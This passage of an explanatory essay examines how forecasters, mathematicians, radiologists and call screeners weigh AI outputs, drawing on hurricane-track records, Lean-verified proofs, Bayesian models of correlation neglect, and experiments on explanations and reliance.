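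His remedy, begun in December 1975, was to compare each office's rain forecasts with the computer's using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so a lower score is better. Suppose the computer gives a 50% chance of rain every day. Its score is 0.5² = 0.25 whether or not it rains. A forecaster who gives 60% on days that turn out wet and 40% on days that turn out dry scores 0.4² = 0.16, an improvement of 36%. Every week the region sent its offices a table ranking them by their improvement over the computer.

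The forecasters' lead over the computer had been shrinking for several years, but it grew again in the first winter of scoring. Snellman reports that the rain forecasts that winter were the best the region had ever issued. This is weak evidence, because it covers one winter with no comparison group and Snellman was arguing for his own programme. But his explanation is plausible, because the ranking rewarded forecasters for departing from the guidance only when they had good reason to.

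He also found that a score can hide what matters. Pilots care most about low cloud and poor visibility. Between March and September 1976, forecasters correctly predicted 28% of the occasions when cloud at the airports in the programme was below 1,000 feet, while the computer managed 11%. The service's official scoring method rated the two about equal. (Forecasters who predict low cloud more often will catch more of it, so one would also want to know how many false alarms they raised.)

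Half a century later, computer forecasts are much better, and communicating them has become a respected part of the job. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), the center's director, Michael Brennan, says forecasters use their expertise to translate a forecast of the storm into a forecast of its hazards, which is what people need to pay attention to. An official deciding on an evacuation needs to know which streets will flood and can't learn that from the storm's predicted position.

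The best of the new models, from Google DeepMind, now predicts where a storm will go more accurately than the forecasters do. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that up to 6 September its track forecasts for the 2026 season were more accurate than the center's official ones, by as much as 30% at five days. It had also led at most time ranges in 2025. It was about level with the center in predicting storms' strength. When Hurricane Isaias formed in October, conventional models at first predicted that it would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. But the center's forecast, which blends several models, predicted the storm's strength more accurately.

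These forecasters can't trace the evidence behind an AI result any better than the radiologists could. A conventional model works from the physics of the atmosphere, whereas DeepMind's finds patterns in thousands of past storms. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that this makes meteorologists "a little uncomfortable", because they like to know why an answer is right. They rely on the model anyway because they have a running record of how its forecasts turned out, which the Urbanside radiologists lacked.

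But the record has to be for the same output the operator is interpreting. The AI model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts showed promise in 2025, but its forecasts of storm strength were worse than assuming the historical average. In August 2026 the European Centre introduced a correction that cut this error to a third when its developers tried it on the 2025 storms. Lowry explains that the correction applies only to the model's single forecast, not to its ensembles, the sets of slightly varied runs that professional forecasters prefer. A forecaster therefore has to know which output is on the screen before deciding how much to trust it.

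Even when DeepMind's tracks are more accurate, the center doesn't just publish them, partly because models can swing back and forth with each new run, every six or twelve hours. Before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors than the center, but its early forecasts jumped around far more. A county that orders an evacuation, cancels it and orders it again may be worse off than one with a slightly less accurate forecast that changes gradually. So when a model shifts, forecasters wait to see whether the shift is a trend. Lowry writes that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady.

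That is a reasonable trade, but nobody has shown that it justifies the 30% gap at five days. Some of that gap may come from forecasters giving the best model too little weight. A program could also provide the steadiness by averaging a model's last few runs. Brennan's point about hazards is a stronger argument for human forecasters, because working out what a storm will do to a particular place, and what the people there need to hear, requires knowledge that a track forecast doesn't contain.

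### Proofs that are correct but not yet understood

In mathematics, a computer can now settle whether a result is correct, but people still have to work out what it means. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released an AI-written proof of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released another less than four hours later. Both came with versions for the proof checker Lean.

The conjecture concerns two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger grids, the two also differ only in their plus and minus signs. There is a fast way to compute the determinant, but in the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that there is none for the permanent. More exactly, he conjectured that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent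 of an *n* × *n* grid eventually exceeds *n*², *n*³ and every other fixed power of *n*.

Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the bounds. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

exp(*c* × (log *n*)^(4/3))

for some constant *c* > 0, and OpenAI's gives the same expression with 5/4 in place of 4/3. A fixed power *n*^*k* equals exp(*k* × log *n*), so either exponent is large enough to overtake it. Anthropic's bound is the stronger of the two. Both are still far below the best known method, which takes roughly 2^*n* operations, so how hard the permanent really is remains open.

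Anthropic's paper proving the algebraic version of P≠NP is 70 pages long, and its Lean version runs to 73,000 lines, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Lean verified every step, but as with any proof checker, a person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended theorem. If the code defined a computation so narrowly that it excluded the fast methods, the theorem could be true but uninteresting. To check this, the person only has to read the final statement and the definitions it depends on, which saves even more reading in larger proofs. Reading all the Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic's models proved the same month, would take 201 days at one line per second, since it has 17.4 million lines according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

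Somebody also has to work out what follows from the theorem. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the famous unproven conjecture that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. A hurried reader could easily conclude that the AI systems had proved that conjecture too. 张 (2026) reports two experts' assessments in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. Tom Gur of Cambridge thinks the work goes far beyond previous techniques but that mathematicians have yet to learn how widely it applies. Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks that P versus NP will need new methods.

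Aaronson had done the same job for another result two weeks earlier. In 2009, he and Andris Ambainis conjectured a limit on what quantum computers can do, and an AI system has now proved it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026), he tells readers that the result rules out one class of large quantum speed-ups, which most experts didn't expect to exist, and doesn't change how anyone builds quantum computers. Unlike most interpreters, he could explain this in a few lines because he had helped pose the question and had proved years earlier what would follow from the answer.

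Understanding why a proof works can take much longer. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, some with Lean versions. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for a wide range of optimisation problems even slightly better approximate solutions are out of reach. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, started reading it that night. In messages printed in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she described the paper as "impossible to read" without AI help, full of irrelevant citations and built on a strange new construction. When she asked OpenAI's model what one component was for, it assembled an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper. She still suspected that a more natural proof might exist.

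Lean can confirm that a theorem is correct, but a mathematician also wants to know which idea made the proof work, whether that idea will work elsewhere and what to try next. Lean's check doesn't provide this information, so the mathematician has to interpret the proof.

Researchers can also publish such proofs without understanding them, which is a problem for conferences. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. The organisers worry about being flooded with papers, and about speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own results. The two previous conferences each drew about 800 submissions. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps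 many more without new rules. STOC's public list shows 1,665, even with a limit of five per author.

For 2027, STOC requires every submission to include a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author explains the work on camera. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should cover the problem and its context, the main ideas behind the proofs, and the technical difficulties and how the authors overcame them. Authors may use AI to help with the slides, but a human author has to give the talk. They can't use the video to correct an error or supply a missing proof. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. If the authors don't upload a video, the organisers treat the paper as withdrawn. STOC's call for papers also requires all listed authors to be human and makes them responsible for the submission.

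The rule requires authors to show that they have interpreted the result and not merely obtained it. This is a sensible test, since somebody who can't explain why a theorem matters or what made it difficult probably hasn't understood it. But it is fairly easy to pass without that understanding. An author could have an AI system write the talk and then rehearse it, and reviewers watching a recording can't ask the basic questions that the organisers are worried about. A short live interview would be harder to fake, but with 1,665 submissions, even ten minutes each would take more than 270 hours. The organisers call the rules an experiment, and they won't announce the accepted papers until February 2027.

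## How much weight to give the AI's result

An operator who disagrees with an AI result has to decide how far to move towards it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, gives an exact answer if she knows how common the condition is and how reliable each source is. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

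odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often a piece of evidence appears when the condition is present, divided by how often it appears when the condition is absent.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that 0.1% of people have, so the odds that a person has it start at 1 to 999. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the people who have the disease and 1% of those who don't, so a flag from either has a likelihood ratio of 70. After one flag, the odds are 70 to 999, a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the same person and their errors are independent, the odds are 70 × 70 to 999, an 83.1% chance. Doctors who treat only patients who are more likely than not to have the disease would therefore treat this person after two flags but not after one.

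Counting people gives the same answer. Among 100,000 people, 100 have the disease and the AI flags 70 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 healthy people, so about one in fifteen of the people it flags has the disease. The doctor then flags 49 of the 70 and about 10 of the 999, so about 83% of the people flagged by both (49 of 59) have the disease.

That last step assumes that the doctor is no more likely to flag one of the 999 healthy people the AI wrongly flagged than any other healthy person. This is very unlikely if both read the same X-ray, because a harmless shadow that resembles a tumour can mislead both. Suppose, using invented figures, that the doctor flags 30% of those 999 people and 90% of the 70 whom the AI rightly flagged. Both then flag 63 people with the disease and about 300 without it, so a person flagged by both has a 17% chance of having the disease. The doctor's overall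 rates can still be 70% and 1%, so testing the doctor and the AI separately would not reveal the problem. If they flagged exactly the same people, the chance would stay at 6.5% after the second flag.

A doctor who arrives at 83% in such a case has counted the same shadow twice. Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*, which means treating two sources as independent when they rest on shared evidence.

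### What the AI adds to what the operator knows

Amin and colleagues work out what correlation neglect costs. In their model, an operator estimates a number, such as tonight's electricity demand, and the loss is the squared error of the estimate. Each source has a *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors, so a more reliable source has a higher precision. The operator starts with general knowledge of precision τ₀ and has evidence of her own with precision τ_H, while the AI's result has precision τ_A. The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the operator already has. The precision that the AI adds to the operator's own is then

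τ̃ = (1 − λ)² / (1/τ_A − λ²/τ_H).

With no overlap, this equals τ_A, the AI's full precision. With complete overlap it is zero, however accurate the AI is by itself.

Suppose a grid controller has 40 pieces of evidence about tonight's demand. The AI has ten, and the controller also has nine of those. If each piece has a precision of 0.1, then τ_H = 4, τ_A = 1 and λ = 0.9. Let τ₀ be 1. The AI's result adds 0.01 / (1 − 0.2025), or about 0.0125, to the precision of the controller's estimate.

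Working alone, the controller has an expected squared error of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.200. If she used the AI's forecast perfectly, this would fall to 1/(1 + 4 + 0.0125), or about 0.1995. If she ignores the overlap, she adds the AI's full precision and believes her total is 6. Her actual error is

1/6 + 2λτ_A/6² = 0.167 + 0.050 = 0.217.

So the AI's forecast, though informative, has made her estimate worse. It has also made her overconfident, because she expects an error of only 0.167. Her mistake is giving the forecast a weight of about 17%, when the ideal is 2.5%.

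Amin and colleagues prove that the AI's effect always splits into two parts:

improvement = value of the information gained − cost of misusing it

For the controller, that is 0.0005 − 0.0172, a net loss of about 0.017. The table shows how the result changes with the overlap when everything else stays the same.

| Overlap (λ) | Error working alone | Error with ideal use of the AI | Error when the operator ignores the overlap |
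|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.177 | 0.178 |
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.190 | 0.194 |
| 0.9 | 0.200 | 0.1995 | 0.217 |

An operator who ignores the overlap still gains from the AI whenever less than half of its evidence is familiar to her. Above one half, she gains only if the AI's precision exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1), which is 4 for the controller. But at the controller's overlap, an AI with a precision above 4 forecasts better alone than she does with or without its help, so no AI would make the pair the best choice.

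The controller's difficulty comes partly from how the AI reports its result. The one piece of evidence she lacks has a precision of 0.1, but the AI combines it with nine others into a single figure, and she can recover only an eighth of that piece's value. If the system displayed it separately, her error could fall to 1/5.1, or 0.196. Amin and colleagues therefore recommend training AI systems to predict what people miss.

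This is theory without any data on people. It assumes that the operator knows exactly how precise each source is and errs only about the overlap, but real operators are usually unsure about both. Few workplaces could determine their overlap, since nobody has a list of the evidence an expert uses.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how professionals combine their own expertise with AI. They recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for hospitals, and drew chest X-rays from the records of 324 Stanford patients. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 research system trained on about 224,000 X-rays. It gives a probability for each of several conditions, using only the image.

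The radiologists read X-rays under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had. Most participants read different patients' X-rays under each condition. A group of 33 in Vietnam read the same 60 patients' X-rays under all four, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers. Another 35 read each patient's X-ray first without the AI and then with it.

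Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues had five experienced chest specialists assess every patient and used the average of their assessments as the standard. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with this panel, which is a reasonable substitute for ground truth but can be wrong.

By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities shrank the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average, and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average distance from the panel's verdict by 4%, though some of this small gain may have come from the study's design, because the panel had seen the history too.

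The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI's probabilities helped when they were close to zero, meaning the AI was confident a condition was absent, and did harm when they were in the middle of the range. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but did harm when radiologists had been confident, usually correctly, that the patient did not have the condition.

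To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule with adjustable weights:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's result) + *d* × log(own odds)

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has *b* = *d* = 1. The radiologists' estimated weights were *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it should get if it were independent. For example, a radiologist who puts the chance of a condition at 20% and then sees an AI result with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise her estimate to 50% under Bayes' rule, but only to about 30% with these weights.

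Underweighting alone can't explain the harm, because someone who adjusts their judgment in the right direction, but not far enough, still ends up better off than someone who doesn't adjust it at all. The best-fitting model therefore also included correlation neglect, meaning that radiologists treated the AI's result as though it came from a different X-ray.

Correlation neglect can even make a radiologist revise her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have some condition, and an AI gives one patient a 30% chance. Taken alone, this is evidence for the condition. But the radiologist has noticed a cloudy patch and put the chance at 60%, and the AI usually gives patients with such patches 60% or more. Its 30% should make her less worried, but if she treats it as independent of what she saw, she becomes more worried. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5% of readings,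 the AI's result was evidence for the condition when taken alone but against it given the radiologist's own view, or the reverse. Accuracy fell in those readings when the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities. It rose in the quarter of readings where the model predicted a clear benefit and fell slightly in the rest, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should usually give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, it did better alone than the radiologists did with its help. When it was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing its result. The radiologists also worked no faster with the AI. In the researchers' calculations for one common finding, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If the cost is high enough, radiologists should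 decide about half of the cases, most of them without AI. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the four researchers, has also argued together with Eric Topol for separating the work of radiologists and AI systems.

The recommendation depends on radiologists continuing to make these errors, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, far more cases should go to a radiologist with AI. Participants had studied fifty examples of the AI's output, but the experiment did not test whether more experience or training would correct their mistakes. Radiologists also differed, and 48% of them improved with the AI. CheXpert could not read a clinical history. A newer system that can would be more accurate, but it would also use more of the same evidence as the radiologist, so it might help an AI-only service more than it helps the radiologist.

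The formula may not hold elsewhere. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, had 377 members of the public judge from photographs whether people were over 21. An AI assistant then displayed "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", without a probability. Participants who were already confident barely changed their estimates when the AI agreed with them, and changed them most when it contradicted them. The type of formula that Agarwal and colleagues used predicts the largest changes among people who are unsure, and it fitted these data worse than two alternatives. Telling participants how accurate the AI was did not change this pattern. Guessing ages is very different from radiology, and the result doesn't affect what Agarwal and colleagues measured directly, such as the harm from middling probabilities. But it is a reason not to apply the figure of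 0.26 to other jobs.

### Trusting the AI too much and too little

The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, but researchers have also documented automation bias, the tendency to follow a system too readily. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews the earlier literature on automation bias and on the opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, in which people who have seen a system make mistakes stop using it even when it is more accurate than they are.

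De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis in cockpits, control rooms and clinics, where a correct answer already exists. Most research on algorithm aversion concerns forecasts of human behaviour, such as which students will do well. Even an excellent forecasting system is often wrong, so users have many more chances to lose faith in it. Studies have also found that complex tasks and time pressure increase overreliance, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces it.

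A person can show both tendencies on the same day, depending on whether the AI agrees with her. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts estimated again with an AI's figure on the screen. When the AI's figure was close to an expert's earlier mistake, the expert tended to stay close to that figure and grew more confident. Under time pressure, the experts relied on the AI more overall, but this link between agreement and reliance weakened.

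An expert who feels reassured by that agreement is making much the same mistake as the doctor who concluded 83%. The expert and the AI looked at the same tissue, so features that misled one could easily have misled the other. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a study of doctors judging the risk of repeated ear infections, in which almost none revised a wrong decision after the AI confirmed it. Such cases made up two-thirds of all errors in the study. The pathology experiment had only 28 participants, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect is, but it identifies a risk that counting overrides would miss, because the operator and the AI agree.

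### Five years of looking for blood clots

Participants in an experiment may not behave as they would with real patients, so Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, examined records from a large American hospital system that introduced an AI tool between 2019 and 2022. The tool looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking an artery in the lungs. The records cover 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans, about half from before the AI was introduced.

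Radiologists agreed with the AI 97% of the time when it found no clot, but only 84% of the time when it flagged one. The base rate could explain this gap, even if radiologists were not reluctant to accept bad news from a machine. About one scan in ten shows a clot. Suppose an AI detects 88% of clots and wrongly flags 2% of the other scans (the 2% is invented). Among 1,000 scans, it would flag 88 with clots and 18 without, so 83% of its flags would be right, compared with almost 99% of its negative results. Radiologists who were never wrong would then accept its flags about as often as these radiologists did.

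The change over time is harder to interpret. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags in the first year but only 12% by the second, and the average then levelled off. They may have learned from seeing how cases turned out that the flags were usually right. Or they may have stopped looking as hard, which would be automation bias. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations, because their records show whether the radiologist and the AI agreed but not an independent diagnosis. After the AI was introduced, death rates and the share of scans on which radiologists diagnosed a clot stayed about the same. That counts against a large effect in either direction, but small gains and losses could easily have offset each other.

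Radiologists also varied widely around the average. In the first year, those who disagreed most with the AI rejected about 65% of its flags. The highest rejection rate fell to 30% by the second year and was back near 50% by the fifth. After years of using the tool, two radiologists at the same hospital could therefore give the same flag very different weights, and at least one of them would be giving it the wrong weight.

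The second scans that some patients had within 30 days do not show how often radiologists were wrong to override the AI. Fewer than 4% of patients had one, and the percentages imply that in only about 48 of these cases had the radiologist originally diagnosed a clot that the AI did not flag. In 54% of those cases, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot on the second scan. But even where both had originally found a clot, they both found one again in only 36% of second scans, presumably in part because doctors treat clots and clots dissolve.

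### Comparing the pair with its better member

AI can help a person do better without the pair doing better than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, using standard deviations to compare tasks scored on different scales. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

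People working with the AI outperformed either alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate this, because the AI was right 73% of the time in both and participants used the same interface.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
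| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong. Someone who knows birds can see that the beak doesn't match the AI's answer, but people who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have no sound basis for rejecting the AI's answer. Bainbridge described the same problem in automated plants.

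Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since had AI agents search for and analyse studies of generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports nearly the same pattern in the latest results, which cover 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell short of the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, which fits the idea that sharing a whole judgement is the difficult arrangement. This comparison is exploratory, though, because the studies with divided work may have differed in other ways.

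The shortfall of 0.35 rests on a small part of the evidence, because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. The comparison is also demanding, because an employer often can't know in advance whether the person or the AI will be better at a new task, and picking the higher of the two scores afterwards favours whichever was raised by chance. Still, the shortfall has appeared in two largely separate sets of studies. An employer who finds that staff do better with an AI system than without it has not shown that they do better than the system would alone.

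### Call screeners who resisted wrong scores

A computer fault let De-Arteaga and colleagues study how people respond to wrong results in real work, which is rarely possible. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began giving staff on its child-protection hotline a risk score from 1 to 20 for each family, like the 17 that the caseworker had to interpret. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the screen also showed a "mandatory" label, and the call screener needed a supervisor's approval not to send an investigator. The county later discovered that some of the input data had come through as zeros. Most scores were still close to correct, but some were far off.

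The screeners did use the score. They sent investigators on about 45% of calls both before and after it was introduced, but afterwards their choices followed it more closely. When the score was wrong, though, they often departed from it. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners sent an investigator to almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose score was too low, but only 15% of the others, so the screeners seem to have had good reasons for their choices.

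They were worse at resisting scores that were too high. Below the very top of the scale, families with inflated scores were about as likely to get a visit as families with correct ones. Among families who wrongly received the mandatory label, 57% got a visit, compared with 66% of everyone who had the label. "Wrong" here means different from what the software would have computed with good data, so even a correctly computed score could have been a poor assessment of the family.

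De-Arteaga and colleagues credit two features of the hotline. Screeners could hear the call and open the county's records themselves, and those records were correct even when the score was wrong. Screeners had also learned the job before the score was introduced, so they knew how to read a file without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied past records and could not test either explanation. They note that screeners hired later might do worse.

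The screeners could have produced this pattern without noticing that anything was wrong with the software, simply by reading each file, forming a view and giving the score moderate weight. This worked because the fault affected the score but not the screeners' evidence. In Amin and colleagues' terms, the two sources had become less dependent on each other, which is when a second opinion is most useful. If the county had shown screeners only a summary drawn from the same faulty data, they would probably have repeated the software's mistakes.

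### When to override

If the answer is either yes or no and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding the AI improves results only if the operator is right in more than half of the cases she overrides. Her overall accuracy doesn't determine whether she is. In the hotel-review task, a participant who always followed the AI would have scored 73%. One who overrode it on ten reviews in a hundred would have scored 77% if she was right about seven of them, but if she was wrong about seven, she would have scored 69%, the score that people with AI actually got.

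Picking ten such reviews is hard for somebody with no special evidence. If participants' errors were independent of the AI's, a person who was right 55% of the time would disagree with it on about 48 reviews in a hundred. The AI would be right on 33 of those and the person on 15. Someone who always chose her own answer would score 55% instead of the AI's 73%. She needs some way to tell which 15 she has right, and feeling more confident is a poor guide unless she knows from past results how often she was right when she felt that way.

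The threshold changes when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Agarwal and colleagues inferred from the treatment choices of the radiologists in their experiment that the typical radiologist regards a false alarm as half as bad as a missed condition. Such a radiologist should recommend follow-up whenever the chance of the condition is above one in three. She should therefore sometimes let an AI's flag stand even when she thinks it is probably wrong, and a manager would be mistaken to count this as automation bias.

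Operators have the best grounds for overriding the AI when they know something that changes what its result means. If a mammogram tool marks nearly every surgical scar, whether or not there is a cancer underneath, a mark on a scar has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A radiologist who knows about the operation should disregard the mark and keep the odds she started with, as the breast radiologists at Urbanside did. If she has no such knowledge and only looks at the same image again, her doubt is much weaker evidence. When the AI is usually more accurate than she is, acting on that doubt will replace a right answer with a wrong one more often than the reverse.

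## Whether explanations and confidence scores help

A caseworker who doubts a score of 17 can do little with the number alone, so designers often add more information. They might list the features that raised the score, such as four earlier calls, or show the probability that a court will remove the child. A language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) could write a paragraph of reasons, with links to the records. For medical scans, designers usually add a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the result. They could also leave out the score and set out the evidence for and against a visit.

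### Explanations that let the operator check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Suppose an AI system's answer is that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze or take the answer on trust. If the system also draws the route, the person can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall.

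Some arithmetic problems are similar. Finding out by hand whether 8,633 is prime takes a while, but if an AI system answers that it isn't, because 89 × 97 = 8,633, anyone can confirm this with one multiplication.

An explanation like this is useful even if the AI is usually wrong. Fok and Weld imagine a person who gets 80% of problems right alone and an AI that gets 10% right. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she accepts those answers and works out the rest herself, for a total of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

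If the drawn route crosses a wall, the maze may still have another way out. Small changes to the task can also remove the benefit of seeing a route. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one doesn't show that the other two are farther away.

A heatmap on a chest X-ray is much less help in checking an AI's answer than a route drawn through a maze. It shows which areas influenced the model's answer, but the doctor still has to decide whether the coloured patch is pneumonia. The heatmap could expose a gross mistake, for instance if the colour falls outside the lungs. Fok and Weld expect such cases to be rare, because an AI can be wrong for plausible reasons. An AI can also give a correct answer with a poor explanation, and a doctor who then rejects the answer makes the result worse.

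Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. In 21 of the other 24, working together gave no such advantage. In the remaining three it did, but it also did when people saw only the AI's answer and a confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the experiments' results were already available to them.

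### Heatmaps from a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heatmaps help clinicians notice a faulty model. The researchers gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with chest X-rays. The clinicians had to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some cases came with predictions from an ordinary model, and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One of these gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

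| What clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the eleven points that clinicians lost to the biased models, and that gain may be due to chance. The 95% interval for the benefit runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so a modest benefit is possible, but even 7.2 points would not have recovered the full loss.

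According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps shown to clinicians highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. That clue helps only a doctor who realises that low bone density is a sign of age, not pneumonia. Jabbour makes a similar point in the article, saying that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means.

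Heatmaps have also added little when the model was sound. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Doctors still want explanations. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), 88% of 33 surveyed physicians agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. Half of the participants trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations.

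### Reasons written by language models

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with a paragraph of reasons, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often participants' final answers were correct.

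| Shown with the AI's answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Reasons | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Reasons and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Seeing the AI's reasons made people follow it more often whether it was right or wrong, but seeing its sources made them follow it more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong.

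The best display therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If these figures are taken at face value, people do better with reasons and sources than with sources alone when the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. But if it were right 90% of the time, participants who saw both would score only about 74%, and would do better by accepting every answer. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so the exact figures won't carry over to other work.

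Some of the reasons contradicted themselves, which showed that the answer was wrong. One answer claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which is only about half. Participants followed wrong answers 70% of the time when the reasons contradicted themselves, compared with 83% when they didn't. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, since anyone can check the claim by dividing the two figures, though most participants evidently didn't.

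Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source either. When the AI was wrong, those who opened a source were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, though people who open sources may be more careful to begin with. Written reasons may also draw attention away from the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess an AI fact-checker's verdicts. Participants found the underlying documents the most useful information but used them less when the screen also showed written reasons.

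Sources can mislead experts too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 physicians dermatology questions, then showed them an AI's answer with passages from guidelines and textbooks. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 cases, the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. Physicians who thought none of the passages supported the AI's answer kept their correct one in 23 of 25 cases, while those who saw support in at least one passage kept it in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and physicians who were already wavering may have been more likely to see support. Still, physicians can easily mistake a passage about the right disease and the right drug for proof of the AI's answer, even when it doesn't support that answer.

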